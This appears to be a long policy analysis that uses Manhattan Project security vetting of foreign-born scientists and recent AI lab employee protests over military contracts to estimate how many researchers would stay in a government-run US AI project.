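The official account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, traces the early push for government support largely to a small group of foreign-born physicists, including Leo Szilard, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller from Hungary, and Enrico Fermi from Italy. In June 1940 Vannevar Bush, the new head of government defence research, reorganised the committee overseeing uranium work and barred foreign-born scientists from membership, according to the history *The Manhattan Project*.

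Foreign scientists could still do research, within limits. Fermi had fled Mussolini in 1938 but was still an Italian citizen. *Bringing Fermi in on the Bomb (1943)* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes how, in September 1940, Vannevar Bush was withholding information from him until the Army decided whether to trust him. After much protest, the Army cleared Fermi for a small part of the work at Columbia University, in a subordinate role. Until at least the summer of 1941, he and Szilard needed 90-day permits to travel within the United States, and Fermi's permit covered only five places. He got full clearance in late 1942. That December, his team in Chicago started the world's first nuclear reactor, more than a year before he became a US citizen in 1944.

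Several others were already citizens. Wigner had naturalised in 1937, Teller and the German physicist Hans Bethe in 1941, and Szilard in 1943. Bethe led the theoretical work at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory.

Bush used Fermi's case to argue that the bomb project needed its own security system, separate from those of the Army and Navy. General Leslie Groves, who took charge in 1942, weighed the risk each person posed against what they could contribute. "Speed of accomplishment was paramount," he recalled, as quoted in the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*. His most disputed choice was J. Robert Oppenheimer, an American with Communist friends and relatives. In June 1943 an Army investigator reported that Oppenheimer might still be connected with the party. Groves ordered his clearance the next month and kept him as director of Los Alamos.

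Officials kept watching the people they had cleared. According to a comment by Stan Norris on Wellerstein's post, Groves gave Fermi a bodyguard who spoke Italian and told the bodyguard to hide that he spoke it. Even in 1944, some officials worried that Fermi would take the project's secrets back to Italy after the war.

Wellerstein doubts that the Manhattan Project would have worked without its scientists of German, Hungarian and Italian descent. That seems plausible, at least within the time available, but nobody can test it. A rule based on descent would have been much broader than one based on citizenship. In 1942 a citizens-only rule would have excluded Fermi and Szilard, but not Wigner, Teller or Bethe.

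### The British Mission

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, predicted that a fairly small amount of uranium-235 could sustain an explosive chain reaction. Britain and the United States began sharing their research that autumn. The exchange shrank in 1942, when the US Army took over the American work and tightened security (Fakley 1983, *The British Mission*).

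Roosevelt and Churchill restored atomic cooperation between their countries with the Quebec Agreement of August 19, 1943. Each country promised not to use the bomb against the other, and to get the other's consent before using it against anyone else or sharing information about it with them. Britain also accepted that the United States could limit British commercial gains from the project after the war.

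Nineteen members of the British Mission worked at Los Alamos, and about 35 joined a uranium-separation team at Berkeley. They could not join the groups at Los Alamos that prepared plutonium, but six of the 19 came to lead joint groups. The mission was a tiny share of the whole project's workforce, which peaked at nearly 129,000 according to AI Frontiers. Groves praised its work but said the United States could have managed without it. He may have been right about the later years, but the early British research probably helped convince American officials that a bomb was feasible.

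Members of the British mission to Los Alamos were supposed to be British citizens. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in Liverpool, refused to give up his nationality because he wanted to rebuild Polish science after the war. Groves soon made an exception for him, and he left for the laboratory in January 1944, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*. Late that year, when it was clear that Germany had abandoned its bomb programme, Rotblat asked to leave.

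People often cite Rotblat as a scientist who gave up weapons work on principle. His departure may also have been partly forced, because by then it suited British diplomats to have only British citizens on the mission. Army intelligence had meanwhile compiled a file alleging he was a Soviet agent.

### Compartmentalisation

Groves also limited what people knew after he hired them, through a policy called compartmentalisation that gave workers only the information they needed for their own tasks. Managers put them in small teams, told them not to discuss other teams' work, and divided up factory blueprints so that few people saw the whole design. In June 1943 Groves and the heads of the Chicago and Los Alamos laboratories agreed which named people could exchange information. They ruled out some subjects, including production reactors and timetables.

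Many scientists hated this policy. Szilard told Congress after the war that it had kept people from realising that they could make enough uranium-235 for bombs, and had delayed the project by 18 months. The American physicist Edward Condon decided after a month at Los Alamos that he would be more useful at his old employer, Westinghouse, and complained that the security policy depressed him. The physicist James Franck conceded that the Army had to be strict, but said the policy had exacted a "stiff price" in wasted talent and lost time.

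Groves thought compartmentalisation made people more efficient because it kept them to their own jobs. Neither his view nor Szilard's figure can be checked, because nobody ran a second project with looser rules. Condon's case does show that strict security can drive away citizens whom no nationality rule would affect.

Los Alamos was more open. Oppenheimer and others insisted that cleared scientists there should be able to discuss each other's problems, and in April 1943 the laboratory held a conference on bomb design partly for that purpose. In return, Groves restricted its exchanges with the other sites, so that information could go in but generally not out. A frontier AI lab, where researchers share code and constantly compare results, probably has more in common with Los Alamos than with a uranium factory. But the openness within Los Alamos also made it a good place to spy.

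### Klaus Fuchs and the American-born spies

Klaus Fuchs was a German Communist who fled to Britain in 1933. The British interned him as an enemy alien early in the war, then released him, and Peierls recruited him for bomb research in 1941. The security service MI5 had concerns, but Fuchs received clearance after Peierls vouched for him (Kassimeris and Price, *‘What did you do to them Klaus?’*, 2023). He offered secrets to the Soviet Union late that year (MI5, *Klaus Fuchs*) and became a British citizen in 1942 (The National Archives, *Klaus Fuchs confesses*). By the time he joined the Manhattan Project in late 1943, he had been in contact with Soviet intelligence for about two years.

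Britain certified that Klaus Fuchs was trustworthy, and the Manhattan Project accepted this without further inquiry, according to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951). FBI director J. Edgar Hoover told Congress that the project had not notified him about Fuchs at the time, according to the 1950 news report *British Atomic Scientist Is Said To Have Given Russia Highly Secret Information*. AI Frontiers must therefore be wrong that the FBI rigorously checked everyone who worked on the project.

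In 1944 Fuchs worked in New York on gaseous diffusion, which became the main American method of enriching uranium. From August 1944 to June 1946 he was at Los Alamos, where he helped make the first bombs and learned about early ideas for a hydrogen bomb. He gave the Soviet Union detailed written data on gaseous diffusion and weapons. The National Counterintelligence Center dates his first disclosure to June 1945, but he confessed to having spied since 1942.

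Later checks also failed to expose him. British officials watched him for several months in 1947 but found nothing, because he had temporarily stopped meeting his Soviet contacts. That November, the US Atomic Energy Commission cleared him for another visit. Decoded Soviet messages eventually exposed him, and he confessed in January 1950.

At least two of the spies at Los Alamos were American by birth. David Greenglass, an Army sergeant and machinist, gave the Soviets a diagram of the bomb and sketches of moulds for its explosive lenses. He had learned far more than his job required. Theodore Hall, a physicist from New York who came to Los Alamos at 18, gave them information about the plutonium bomb. Decoded messages implicated Hall, but prosecutors never charged him, and the public did not learn of his role until the 1990s.

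The table shows whom a rule requiring US citizenship would have excluded in early 1944:

| Person | Citizenship in early 1944 | Excluded? | Known to have spied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi | Italian | Yes | No |
| Bethe and Teller | American, naturalised | No | No |
| Frisch and Peierls | British, naturalised | Yes | No |
| Fuchs | British, naturalised | Yes | Yes |
| Greenglass and Hall | American by birth | No | Yes |

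The rule would have kept out the most damaging spy, which is a serious argument for exclusion. The Joint Committee estimated that Fuchs, Greenglass and two physicists from the British and Canadian programmes had together advanced the Soviet bomb by at least 18 months, with Fuchs contributing by far the most. Like Szilard's 18 months, this estimate is a judgement. The committee did not know about Hall, and it counted Bruno Pontecorvo, although nobody has proved that he spied.

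But because officials focused on nationality, they worried about the wrong country. They feared that scientists from Germany and Italy might help the Axis, but found no Axis espionage against the project during the war. Fuchs spied for the Soviet Union, where he had neither been born nor lived. A check on Communist ties would have raised questions about him and Greenglass, who had joined the Young Communist League as a teenager, but a strict check would also have excluded Oppenheimer.

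### The 1946 Act and the British bomb

Fuchs returned to Britain in mid-1946, shortly before Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The Act banned exchanges with other countries, even on industrial uses of atomic energy, until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Anyone who passed on restricted data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty. The Act gave Britain no exemption and, as the historian Andrew Brown notes, overrode the wartime agreements from the American point of view.

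The Act was less strict about individuals. Section 10 generally required the FBI to investigate a person's character, associations and loyalty before that person could see restricted data, but it set no citizenship test, unlike present clearance rules.

Britain responded by building its own bomb. It had made contingency plans to produce plutonium as early as September 1945 and began building its nuclear sites in 1946, according to NDA Archives, which holds records of the British nuclear industry. William Penney, who had led a group at Los Alamos, directed the weapons work, and Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952. After Congress changed the law in 1958, Britain and the United States resumed cooperation and found that their weapons technology had become remarkably similar, Fakley writes.

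The Act may have delayed Britain's bomb but did not prevent it, and the two allies each paid to solve many of the same problems. Britain could build the bomb alone because it had scientists with wartime experience and a government willing to pay for reactors. An ally that lost access to American AI would need experienced researchers and a great deal of computing power to build its own.

### Qian Xuesen and Bruno Pontecorvo

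Critics of restrictions often cite Qian Xuesen (Tsien Hsue-shen), who came to the United States from China as a student in the 1930s and became a leading rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology. He did military research during the Second World War, and the Army later gave him the temporary rank of colonel and sent him to Germany to interview captured rocket engineers.

According to Day's *A dragon in winter*, the FBI accused Qian of being a Communist in 1950, mainly because of friendships and social gatherings in the late 1930s, and revoked his clearance. Two weeks later he announced that he was moving to China for good. The government stopped him from leaving and kept him under virtual house arrest for five years, on the theory that his secrets would go out of date, then deported him in 1955. Day argues that officials overlooked how much more valuable Qian was than any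 secrets he knew.

Qian helped found China's missile programme, and had to begin by teaching students basic aeronautical engineering. China tested a medium-range missile, the DF-2A, in 1964 and launched its first satellite in 1970. Erickson (2014), in *China's Space Development History*, calls Qian's role critical, but also credits Soviet assistance, about 100 other Western-trained scientists who returned around the same time, and the very high priority Chinese leaders gave to missiles.

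Some common claims about Qian go further than the evidence:

- The Cox Report, which a congressional committee produced in the late 1990s, presumed that he had spied for China and said that he had worked on the Titan missile. Aftergood (2008), in *Tsien Hsue-shen and the Secret of Time Travel*, found the Titan claim in a Defense Intelligence Agency briefing too. It can't be true, because the government awarded the first Titan contract in October 1955, after Qian had left. The United States never charged him with espionage.
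- The Los Angeles Times' *Qian Xuesen dies at 98; rocket scientist helped establish Jet Propulsion Laboratory* reported that he was credited with leading China to put a person in space in 2003. That programme began in 1992, when he was 80.
- Dan Kimball, a former Navy Secretary, called the deportation "the stupidest thing this country ever did", as the Nuclear Museum records. He may have been right, but Qian's biographer Iris Chang acknowledged that little is known about his actual work on Chinese missiles. Nobody can say how many years he saved China.

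Exclusion led Qian to decide within weeks to leave America, although he later changed his mind and tried to clear his name. His case is famous because it ended so badly for the United States. Scientists who lost their clearances and went on teaching there get much less attention, so his case does not show how often exclusion helps a rival.

Pontecorvo's case is harder to interpret. He was an Italian-born physicist at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre, who had become a British citizen in 1948. After Fuchs's arrest, Pontecorvo told a security officer that his brother was a Communist, and officials arranged to move him to a university post. He defected to the Soviet Union in September 1950. He later blamed his defection on witch-hunts and pressure from vetting. But he had lied about his own Communist sympathies, so officials may have been right to want him away from secrets.

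His defection increased suspicion of other foreign-born scientists in Britain. That November, the minister responsible told Parliament that Harwell still employed 13 naturalised Britons, six of them formerly German, even after two damaging cases (Hansard, 1950). He said the general rule was to employ only British-born people in such work, but that he considered exceptions personally.

### How AI differs

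The Manhattan Project is a poor guide to how many researchers would stay in a state AI project. Many of its refugee scientists had fled fascism and feared that Germany would build the bomb first. Rotblat left once that danger had passed. Researchers at AI labs may worry about China's progress, but few have as strong a personal reason to work for the US government as those refugees had.

The refugees' history also made them easier to trust. Fermi had left Italy to escape its government, whereas a Chinese researcher in California may have left China on good terms and still have parents there. The success of the wartime refugees therefore doesn't resolve the concern about pressure on relatives.

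Fermi had no private bomb project to move to, but an AI researcher who dislikes government rules can look for a job at another lab or a start-up. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would do that if the government told them to live in rural North Dakota. A government takeover of every American lab would remove many of those alternatives, but not jobs abroad.

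The government controlled the atomic bomb project almost from the start, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made it the owner of all the country's fissionable material. Scientists who went to Los Alamos knew they were joining a secret military programme. Today's AI researchers joined private companies, often in return for shares, and a government takeover would change the terms of jobs they already have. The government would also have to deal with foreign staff who already know the labs' secrets. During the war, the Army took the unusual step of drafting some suspected spies from the Berkeley laboratory and giving them harmless postings where it could watch them.

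## What AI lab employees have said and done about government control

Researchers unaffected by nationality rules can still refuse to work for the government. Since 2018, thousands of AI company employees have signed letters about government or military work, but only about 15 people are known to have resigned in the three main protests against Pentagon contracts. All of them worked for private companies. No US frontier lab has come under state control, so nobody has yet had to decide whether to stay at one after a government takeover.

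### Project Maven at Google

In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. In April about 4,000 employees signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google "should not be in the business of war" (Castelino, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*, 2018). About a dozen then resigned. One of them told Gizmodo that they had grown less and less impressed with how the company treated people's concerns (*Google employees resign in protest against Pentagon contract*, 2018).

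By June 1 the petition had more than 4,600 signatures, according to Firstpost's *Google to not renew contract with the US military for Project Maven*. Google's parent company had about 85,000 employees at the time, so roughly 5 percent had signed and one in 7,000 had resigned. On June 1 Google told staff it would let the contract lapse in March 2019, but The Intercept (2018) reported that the company didn't promise to avoid other military AI contracts.

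This was a victory for a protest with so few resignations. Google's management presumably worried that thousands more might resign, or that hiring would become harder. However, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Pentagon carried on with the project and that Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone work. The employees had leverage over Google because it could drop the Pentagon as a customer, which a lab taken over by the government could not do.

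### The threat to leave OpenAI

The largest threat by employees to quit a frontier lab was over the dismissal of a chief executive, not government control. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter saying they might resign and follow him to Microsoft unless the board stepped down. Microsoft had said it would have jobs for all of them. Altman was back in charge within five days, and most of the board left. A few senior people did resign, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, but they soon returned.

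In this case the threat alone was enough, since losing nine-tenths of the staff would have left the board with very little to run. The threat was believable because Microsoft had the money and computers for a whole team to continue the same work. The employees also had a financial reason to sign. They were about to be able to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the board's decision had put that sale in doubt.

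A government that took over a single lab could face the same kind of threat. If it took over all of them, staff would have no other lab to move to, at least in the United States. It is also unclear how many of the 700 would have moved to Microsoft. Some probably signed because nearly everyone around them had, and the letter worked before anyone had to follow through.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

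In February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a deadline to accept "all lawful use" of its models. Employees at Google and OpenAI responded with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". In it, they asked their companies to keep refusing to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*.

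The open letter from Google and OpenAI employees had 223 signatures on Friday, February 27 (Lee, 2026). A day later it had 666, with 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI (*Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns*, 2026). By March 10 the total was nearly 900. The 573 were 0.3 percent of Google's roughly 187,000 employees. But most Google employees don't work on AI models, so the share among researchers must have been much higher.

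Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, and OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. At least one OpenAI employee left over the agreement. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics operations since November 2024, resigned on March 7. OpenAI then pointed out that she was not a researcher, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026).

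More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, also signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Nolan notes that they signed in a personal capacity. Signing was still a bold step for Dean, whose employer was negotiating with the Pentagon.

These protests opposed particular uses of AI, not all work for the state. Kalinowski wrote that "AI has an important role in national security", but objected to surveillance without judicial oversight and weapons without human authorisation, as Fortune reported. The open letter objected to the same two uses. An employee who signed it could consistently join a government project on cyber defence but quit one that built autonomous weapons.

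### Google's classified contract

In April, more than 600 Google employees, including hundreds of AI researchers, signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work, according to the organisers cited in Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). Google signed a contract for such work on the day that article appeared, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

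The letter had about 1,000 signatures by early May, and Google kept the contract. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, gives several reasons why the protest had less effect than in 2018:

- Layoffs and automation have weakened employees' bargaining position.
- After Maven, Google closed many of the internal mailing lists and the social network that staff had used to organise. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned in 2018, said this had made organising harder.
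- OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, and Anthropic's treatment showed what refusing could cost.
- Google never clearly told its staff about the contract, so some did not know that there was anything to protest about.

The last point also makes the number of signatures hard to interpret. One thousand signers are about 0.5 percent of Google's workforce, and employees who didn't sign may have disagreed with the letter, been afraid to sign, not cared, or never seen it.

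Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent about two months trying to prevent the deal and then quit. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) explains why he did not try to organise a mass resignation. He thought Google would not care if 100 random research engineers left, because a few hard-to-replace people drive the teams. He thought it might be enough for ten of those people to leave, or only Jeff Dean, who helped lead the Gemini project. Turner collected about 250 signatures from colleagues asking Dean to act, wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and had lunch with Dean.

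The plan failed, though the court brief that Dean signed may have slowed the deal. Turner quotes a New York Times report that the brief added to some officials' concerns about Google, because they remembered Maven and feared that the company might back out again. So employee protest can make the government more reluctant to buy from a company even when it doesn't persuade the company itself.

If Turner is right about who matters, the number of resignations is a poor measure of the damage from a takeover, because losing five key people could set a lab back more than losing 50 other engineers. His view is an untested guess about his own company, but it fits how labs compete for a small number of senior researchers.

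Dean's case also shows that a promise can be a poor predictor of resignation. In 2018 he joined DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis and other senior staff in pledging not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner thinks that after the classified deal they should have explained themselves, dropped the pledge or quit. They could answer that the contract doesn't commit Google to building such weapons and states that the models are not intended for use in them without appropriate human oversight, although that wording is not binding. Hassabis has argued that Google needs to work with democratic governments. Dean left that summer, but no public information connects his departure to the Pentagon.

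In a farewell letter that colleagues received in May, René Mayrhofer, Google's director for Android platform security, gave the contract as his reason for resigning (TechRadar's *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*). He also had a tenured professorship in Austria, according to AskFuzz's *Google director quits over military AI contract*, so he was not giving up his only job. Of the three people named here who resigned over the Pentagon agreements in 2026, only Turner did research on frontier models.

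Staff in Britain tried to gain influence without leaving. In May, DeepMind employees there asked Google to recognise two unions, in a bid covering about 1,000 people (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). The widely reported 98 percent vote in favour was only among DeepMind members of one of the unions, according to Computer Weekly. The employees' demands included an end to the use of Google's AI by the US and Israeli militaries. Google rejected the request but offered talks through Britain's conciliation service (Morningstar, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*).

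A union could bargain with Google about these demands, but it would have much less leverage over the US government. An order like the one in June could cut off the London staff's access to a US company's models whether or not they were on strike.

Turner made one of the few direct comments on a takeover when he wrote to colleagues in February that it was "unacceptable to nationalize a lab" to force it to supply autonomous weapons and mass profiling tools. More than 125 people reacted with a heart, but his message was long and mostly about the Pentagon's pressure on Anthropic, so the hearts are weak evidence of their views on public ownership itself. Turner's proposal would have allowed uses such as missile defence. His campaign had begun with anger at killings by federal immigration officers, which suggests that some employees' willingness to work for the state would depend on who was running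 it.

### The July letter and a September resignation

On July 28, 2026, employees of several frontier labs published "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. A copy of the signature list that akrolsmir (2026) saved that day has 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. Five days later, Willison (2026) gave the total as 1,324.

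The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a calculation by Andrew Trask that compares the signatures with the number of employees on LinkedIn:

| Company | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

LinkedIn totals are approximate because people can be slow to update their profiles. The comparison also leaves out seniority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed the letter. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed it, so signing it was much safer than signing a protest against one's own employer.

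The letter asked for government action, so employees who fear AI won't necessarily refuse to work under the state. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that democratic processes, not individual labs, should determine the pace of progress. But signing the letter doesn't imply willingness to join a state project. The text does not call for a pause, and the signers disagree among themselves, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Vie McCoy, also at OpenAI, signed while promising to resist a "bureaucratic hell" of endless approvals. Dean Ball, who was working at OpenAI by July, also signed, having earlier predicted that top engineers would leave a government project in rural North Dakota.

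Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher, signed in July and resigned in September. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", and said he was leaving the industry, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

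Coxon was objecting to the race between labs, so his resignation should not count as a protest against government control. He might have welcomed a takeover that slowed the race. One meant to beat China would presumably have made things worse in his view, since he complained of "excessive paranoia" about China inside the industry. Some key staff at Anthropic publicly endorsed his warning but stayed in their jobs (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

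### Surveys of AI professionals and foreign graduates

Surveys should give a better picture of employees' views than letters, which are signed only by people who agree with them, but the relevant surveys are old and small. In 2020 CSET published a survey of 160 AI professionals in the United States. About three-quarters felt positive or neutral about working on AI projects funded by the Defense Department, and respondents preferred humanitarian projects to battlefield ones.

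This makes the Maven petition look unrepresentative of the profession. But the survey came before ChatGPT, and taking on a Pentagon-funded project is a much smaller commitment than joining a secret state laboratory. People with strong opinions were also probably more likely to respond.

Surveys of foreign researchers measure where they want to live, not whether they would work for the government. Their answers about where to live are at least close to what researchers do, since 74 percent of foreign-born AI PhDs told CSET that they planned to seek permanent residency or citizenship, and a similar share of US-trained AI PhDs stay in the US.

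Asking people about specific plans, such as applying for a green card, predicts their behaviour much better than asking vaguer questions, such as whether they have considered leaving or how they feel about the country. The share of scientists in Xie and colleagues' survey who had considered leaving was far higher than the share of AI researchers in the Carnegie sample who actually left.

### Shares, visas, computing power and mission

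Shares that have not yet vested (become the employee's to keep) give employees a strong reason to postpone resigning. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. Giving them up was unusual, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. Other researchers who resigned over safety had typically worked for years first. By contrast, the OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a conference room allegedly refused to leave before his shares had vested.

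Once employees can sell their vested shares, the same wealth makes it easier to quit. Anthropic's planned share offering could therefore leave many researchers able to resign on principle just when a takeover was under discussion. The terms of the takeover would also affect who stayed. If the government paid employees for all their shares at once, it would remove a main reason to stay. If it paid in instalments to people who kept working, many would probably wait. If it cancelled the shares without compensation, even staff with no objection to defence work would have a strong reason to leave, because they would lose the earnings that had kept them there.

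Work visas deter employees from quitting more than shares do. An American researcher who quits in protest can take six months off, while a British colleague on a work visa would have only the 60-day grace period to find another employer. She also has more reason to keep quiet, since even signing a letter anonymously requires her to trust whoever verifies that she works there. Protests at US labs may therefore underrepresent foreign staff.

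The people most at risk of exclusion are often the least free to resign. In a takeover, a visa holder who dislikes the project but needs the job might stay until a clearance rule forced her out. She would then be counted as excluded, although she would have preferred to leave.

The need for computing power limits everyone's choice of employer in a similar way, because few employers have enough of it. If all the American ones came under the same authority, quitting would mean moving abroad or changing fields. Turner and Mayrhofer could object to Google's contract and continue their careers elsewhere. Under a general takeover, a researcher with the same objection would have to give up much more, so fewer might act on it. But the objection would also be stronger, because everyone in a state project would be working for the government, whereas most Google employees never worked on anything military.

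A researcher who thinks AI could kill everyone may stay to make it safer, or leave because she no longer believes staying helps. Turner argues that senior people at Google kept a "seat at the table" and got no binding limits in return. They could reply that the terms might have been worse without them. A state project would probably also lead some safety researchers to stay and others to leave, at least until its purpose became clear.

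### How signatures compare with resignations

In the protests where both numbers are known, far fewer people resigned than signed:

| Protest | Signatures | Share of staff | Known resignations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | More than 4,600 | About 5% | About 12 | Google let the contract lapse |
| OpenAI board, 2023 | More than 700 | More than 90% | A few, soon reversed | Altman returned |
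| "We Will Not Be Divided", 2026 | Nearly 900 | About 0.3% of Google on February 28 | At least 1, at OpenAI | OpenAI and later Google signed with the Pentagon |
| Google's classified work, 2026 | About 1,000 | About 0.5% | At least 2 | Google kept the contract |

About one Google employee resigned over Maven for every 380 signatures. This ratio isn't a good measure of how many signers were willing to resign, because Google gave in and most of the others no longer had a reason to leave. OpenAI's employees didn't need to carry out their threat either, so it is also unclear how many of them would have left.

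The 2026 protest at Google is more informative because it failed. The contract went ahead, but only two people are publicly known to have resigned over it. This suggests that most signers were unhappy but not ready to quit over a contract that hardly changed their daily work.

Public resignations also undercount the people who left over the contract. Most people who leave a company don't publicly explain why, and those who hope to work in the industry again have good reason to give a bland explanation. Dean's departure may or may not have been related to the Pentagon. Estimating how many others left quietly would require comparing departures from the affected teams before and after the contract, and the labs don't publish those figures.

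These cases leave a wide range of possible departures from the hypothetical lab of 1,000 researchers. If a takeover with a citizenship rule left the lab with 650 citizens, fewer than one of them would quit at Maven's rate of resignation. Nearly 600 might quit if they felt as strongly as OpenAI's staff did in 2023 and had somewhere to go. The opening section's guess of a tenth would mean 65 departures. The number would probably be closer to the Maven end, because the researchers' alternatives would be much worse than Microsoft was for OpenAI's staff. But if the government cancelled their shares or ordered them to build autonomous weapons, several times as many as 65 could easily leave.

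## Plans for a government takeover and estimates of who would remain

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known plan for a state-run AI project in a long manifesto in June 2024. The project would have room for only a few hundred researchers, so the government could probably find enough Americans to fill it, but it is less clear whether they would be the researchers the project needs.

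### Aschenbrenner's "The Project"

In "The Project", a chapter of his manifesto *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will take charge of building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. He thinks no start-up could keep such a system from Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should have sole command of something so powerful.

He expects a core team of "a few hundred researchers" to move to a secure location. They would face extreme vetting and constant monitoring, and would work in a SCIF, a sealed facility for handling secrets. They would also have "reduced freedom to leave". He doesn't say whether that means leaving the site or the job, which would matter a lot to anyone deciding whether to join.

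Aschenbrenner thinks the labs would probably merge "more-or-less 'voluntarily'" into a joint venture, without the government having to nationalise them outright. He compares this arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Researchers might then remain company employees on company salaries.

He discusses foreigners mainly as allies. He would bring in Britain, Japan, South Korea and other democracies under a pact like the wartime Quebec Agreement on the atomic bomb. He does not estimate how many of today's researchers would pass the vetting or agree to go.

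### Gladstone AI on foreign researchers

Harris and Harris discuss foreign staff much more directly in their 2025 report for Gladstone AI. A senior researcher at a leading lab told them that "well over 50%" of its researchers were foreign-born, and that a "pretty high portion" of employees were Chinese nationals. These are one anonymous person's estimates, though they are plausible.

Intelligence professionals told Harris and Harris how the Chinese authorities put pressure on researchers abroad. Officials start by limiting a relative's healthcare or career and can go as far as imprisoning family members. Harris and Harris write that some US citizens of Chinese origin face the same pressure. If a state project took this seriously, it would exclude most Chinese nationals and refuse clearances to many naturalised Americans.

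They still don't propose a ban, because so many of the best researchers come from abroad. Instead they suggest "aggressively expanding" the Limited Access Authorization, the narrow exception for non-citizens. To help Chinese researchers, the government would have to rewrite the authorization's conditions, not just approve more applications.

Harris and Harris also want private firms to vet staff faster than the government does, using sources that ordinary investigators neglect, such as advertising data from phones and records in foreign languages. An executive order would tie access to the results and let labs dismiss people who failed. The order would need careful wording, because the discrimination statute makes an exception when an order requires an employer to discriminate by citizenship, but perhaps not when it only allows this.

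They recognise that the government would have to decide what to do with researchers who failed. These researchers would already know the lab's secrets, so dismissing them could create a new risk. The report says "executive authorities and other tools" could help, but the published version blacks out what they are.

The project would also need new buildings far from cities to prevent eavesdropping. Harris and Harris accept that some researchers wouldn't leave San Francisco, but suspect that many of the best would go because they see the work as a calling. Dean Ball predicted the opposite about top engineers. Harris and Harris interviewed lab staff, but people willing to discuss superintelligence with a security consultancy may be unusually committed to it.

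### The case against a state project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang agree that US labs depend heavily on Chinese researchers, but conclude that the government should not attempt such a project. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

The main objection in "Superintelligence Strategy" is that China would try to stop the United States from gaining a permanent advantage. China could see a huge desert compound by satellite, and could hack the project, bribe or threaten insiders, or even attack the data centre. The paper calls the resulting stand-off "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

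They also make an argument about staff:

1. Keeping out the most capable states would take years of extreme effort, and might not work.
2. It would mean removing many of the researchers. They write that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of the researchers at most US AI companies, and that many of their colleagues would also find it hard to get clearances.
3. Removing these people all at once would drive them abroad and make the United States less competitive.
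4. The remaining researchers would have to move to an isolated site to limit leaks.

Hendrycks and colleagues give no source for the percentage, and "double-digit" could mean 10 percent or 40. They also don't estimate how many of the people removed would go abroad. The argument doesn't depend on an exact number, because excluding even 10 percent of the researchers would be a large loss for little protection if China could sabotage or steal from the project anyway.

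Harris and Harris would answer that a lab which China can freely steal from has no lead to protect, so the United States must accept the loss of foreign staff. Hendrycks and colleagues disagree with them mostly about how much security is achievable. They would settle for stopping terrorists and ideological insiders, partly because they consider the public release of dangerous model weights a greater threat than theft by a rival superpower. A lab can meet that lower standard by limiting who handles the weights and vetting applicants better with the government's help, while keeping most of its foreign staff.

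### Proposals in 2026 and doubts about a takeover

In June 2026 President Trump said the government might take equity stakes in leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) described a proposed "Public Wealth Fund" to which OpenAI would donate shares, and reported that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further. A minority stake would not by itself let officials decide who works on frontier models, so it would not be a takeover in the sense used here, though it might make one easier later.

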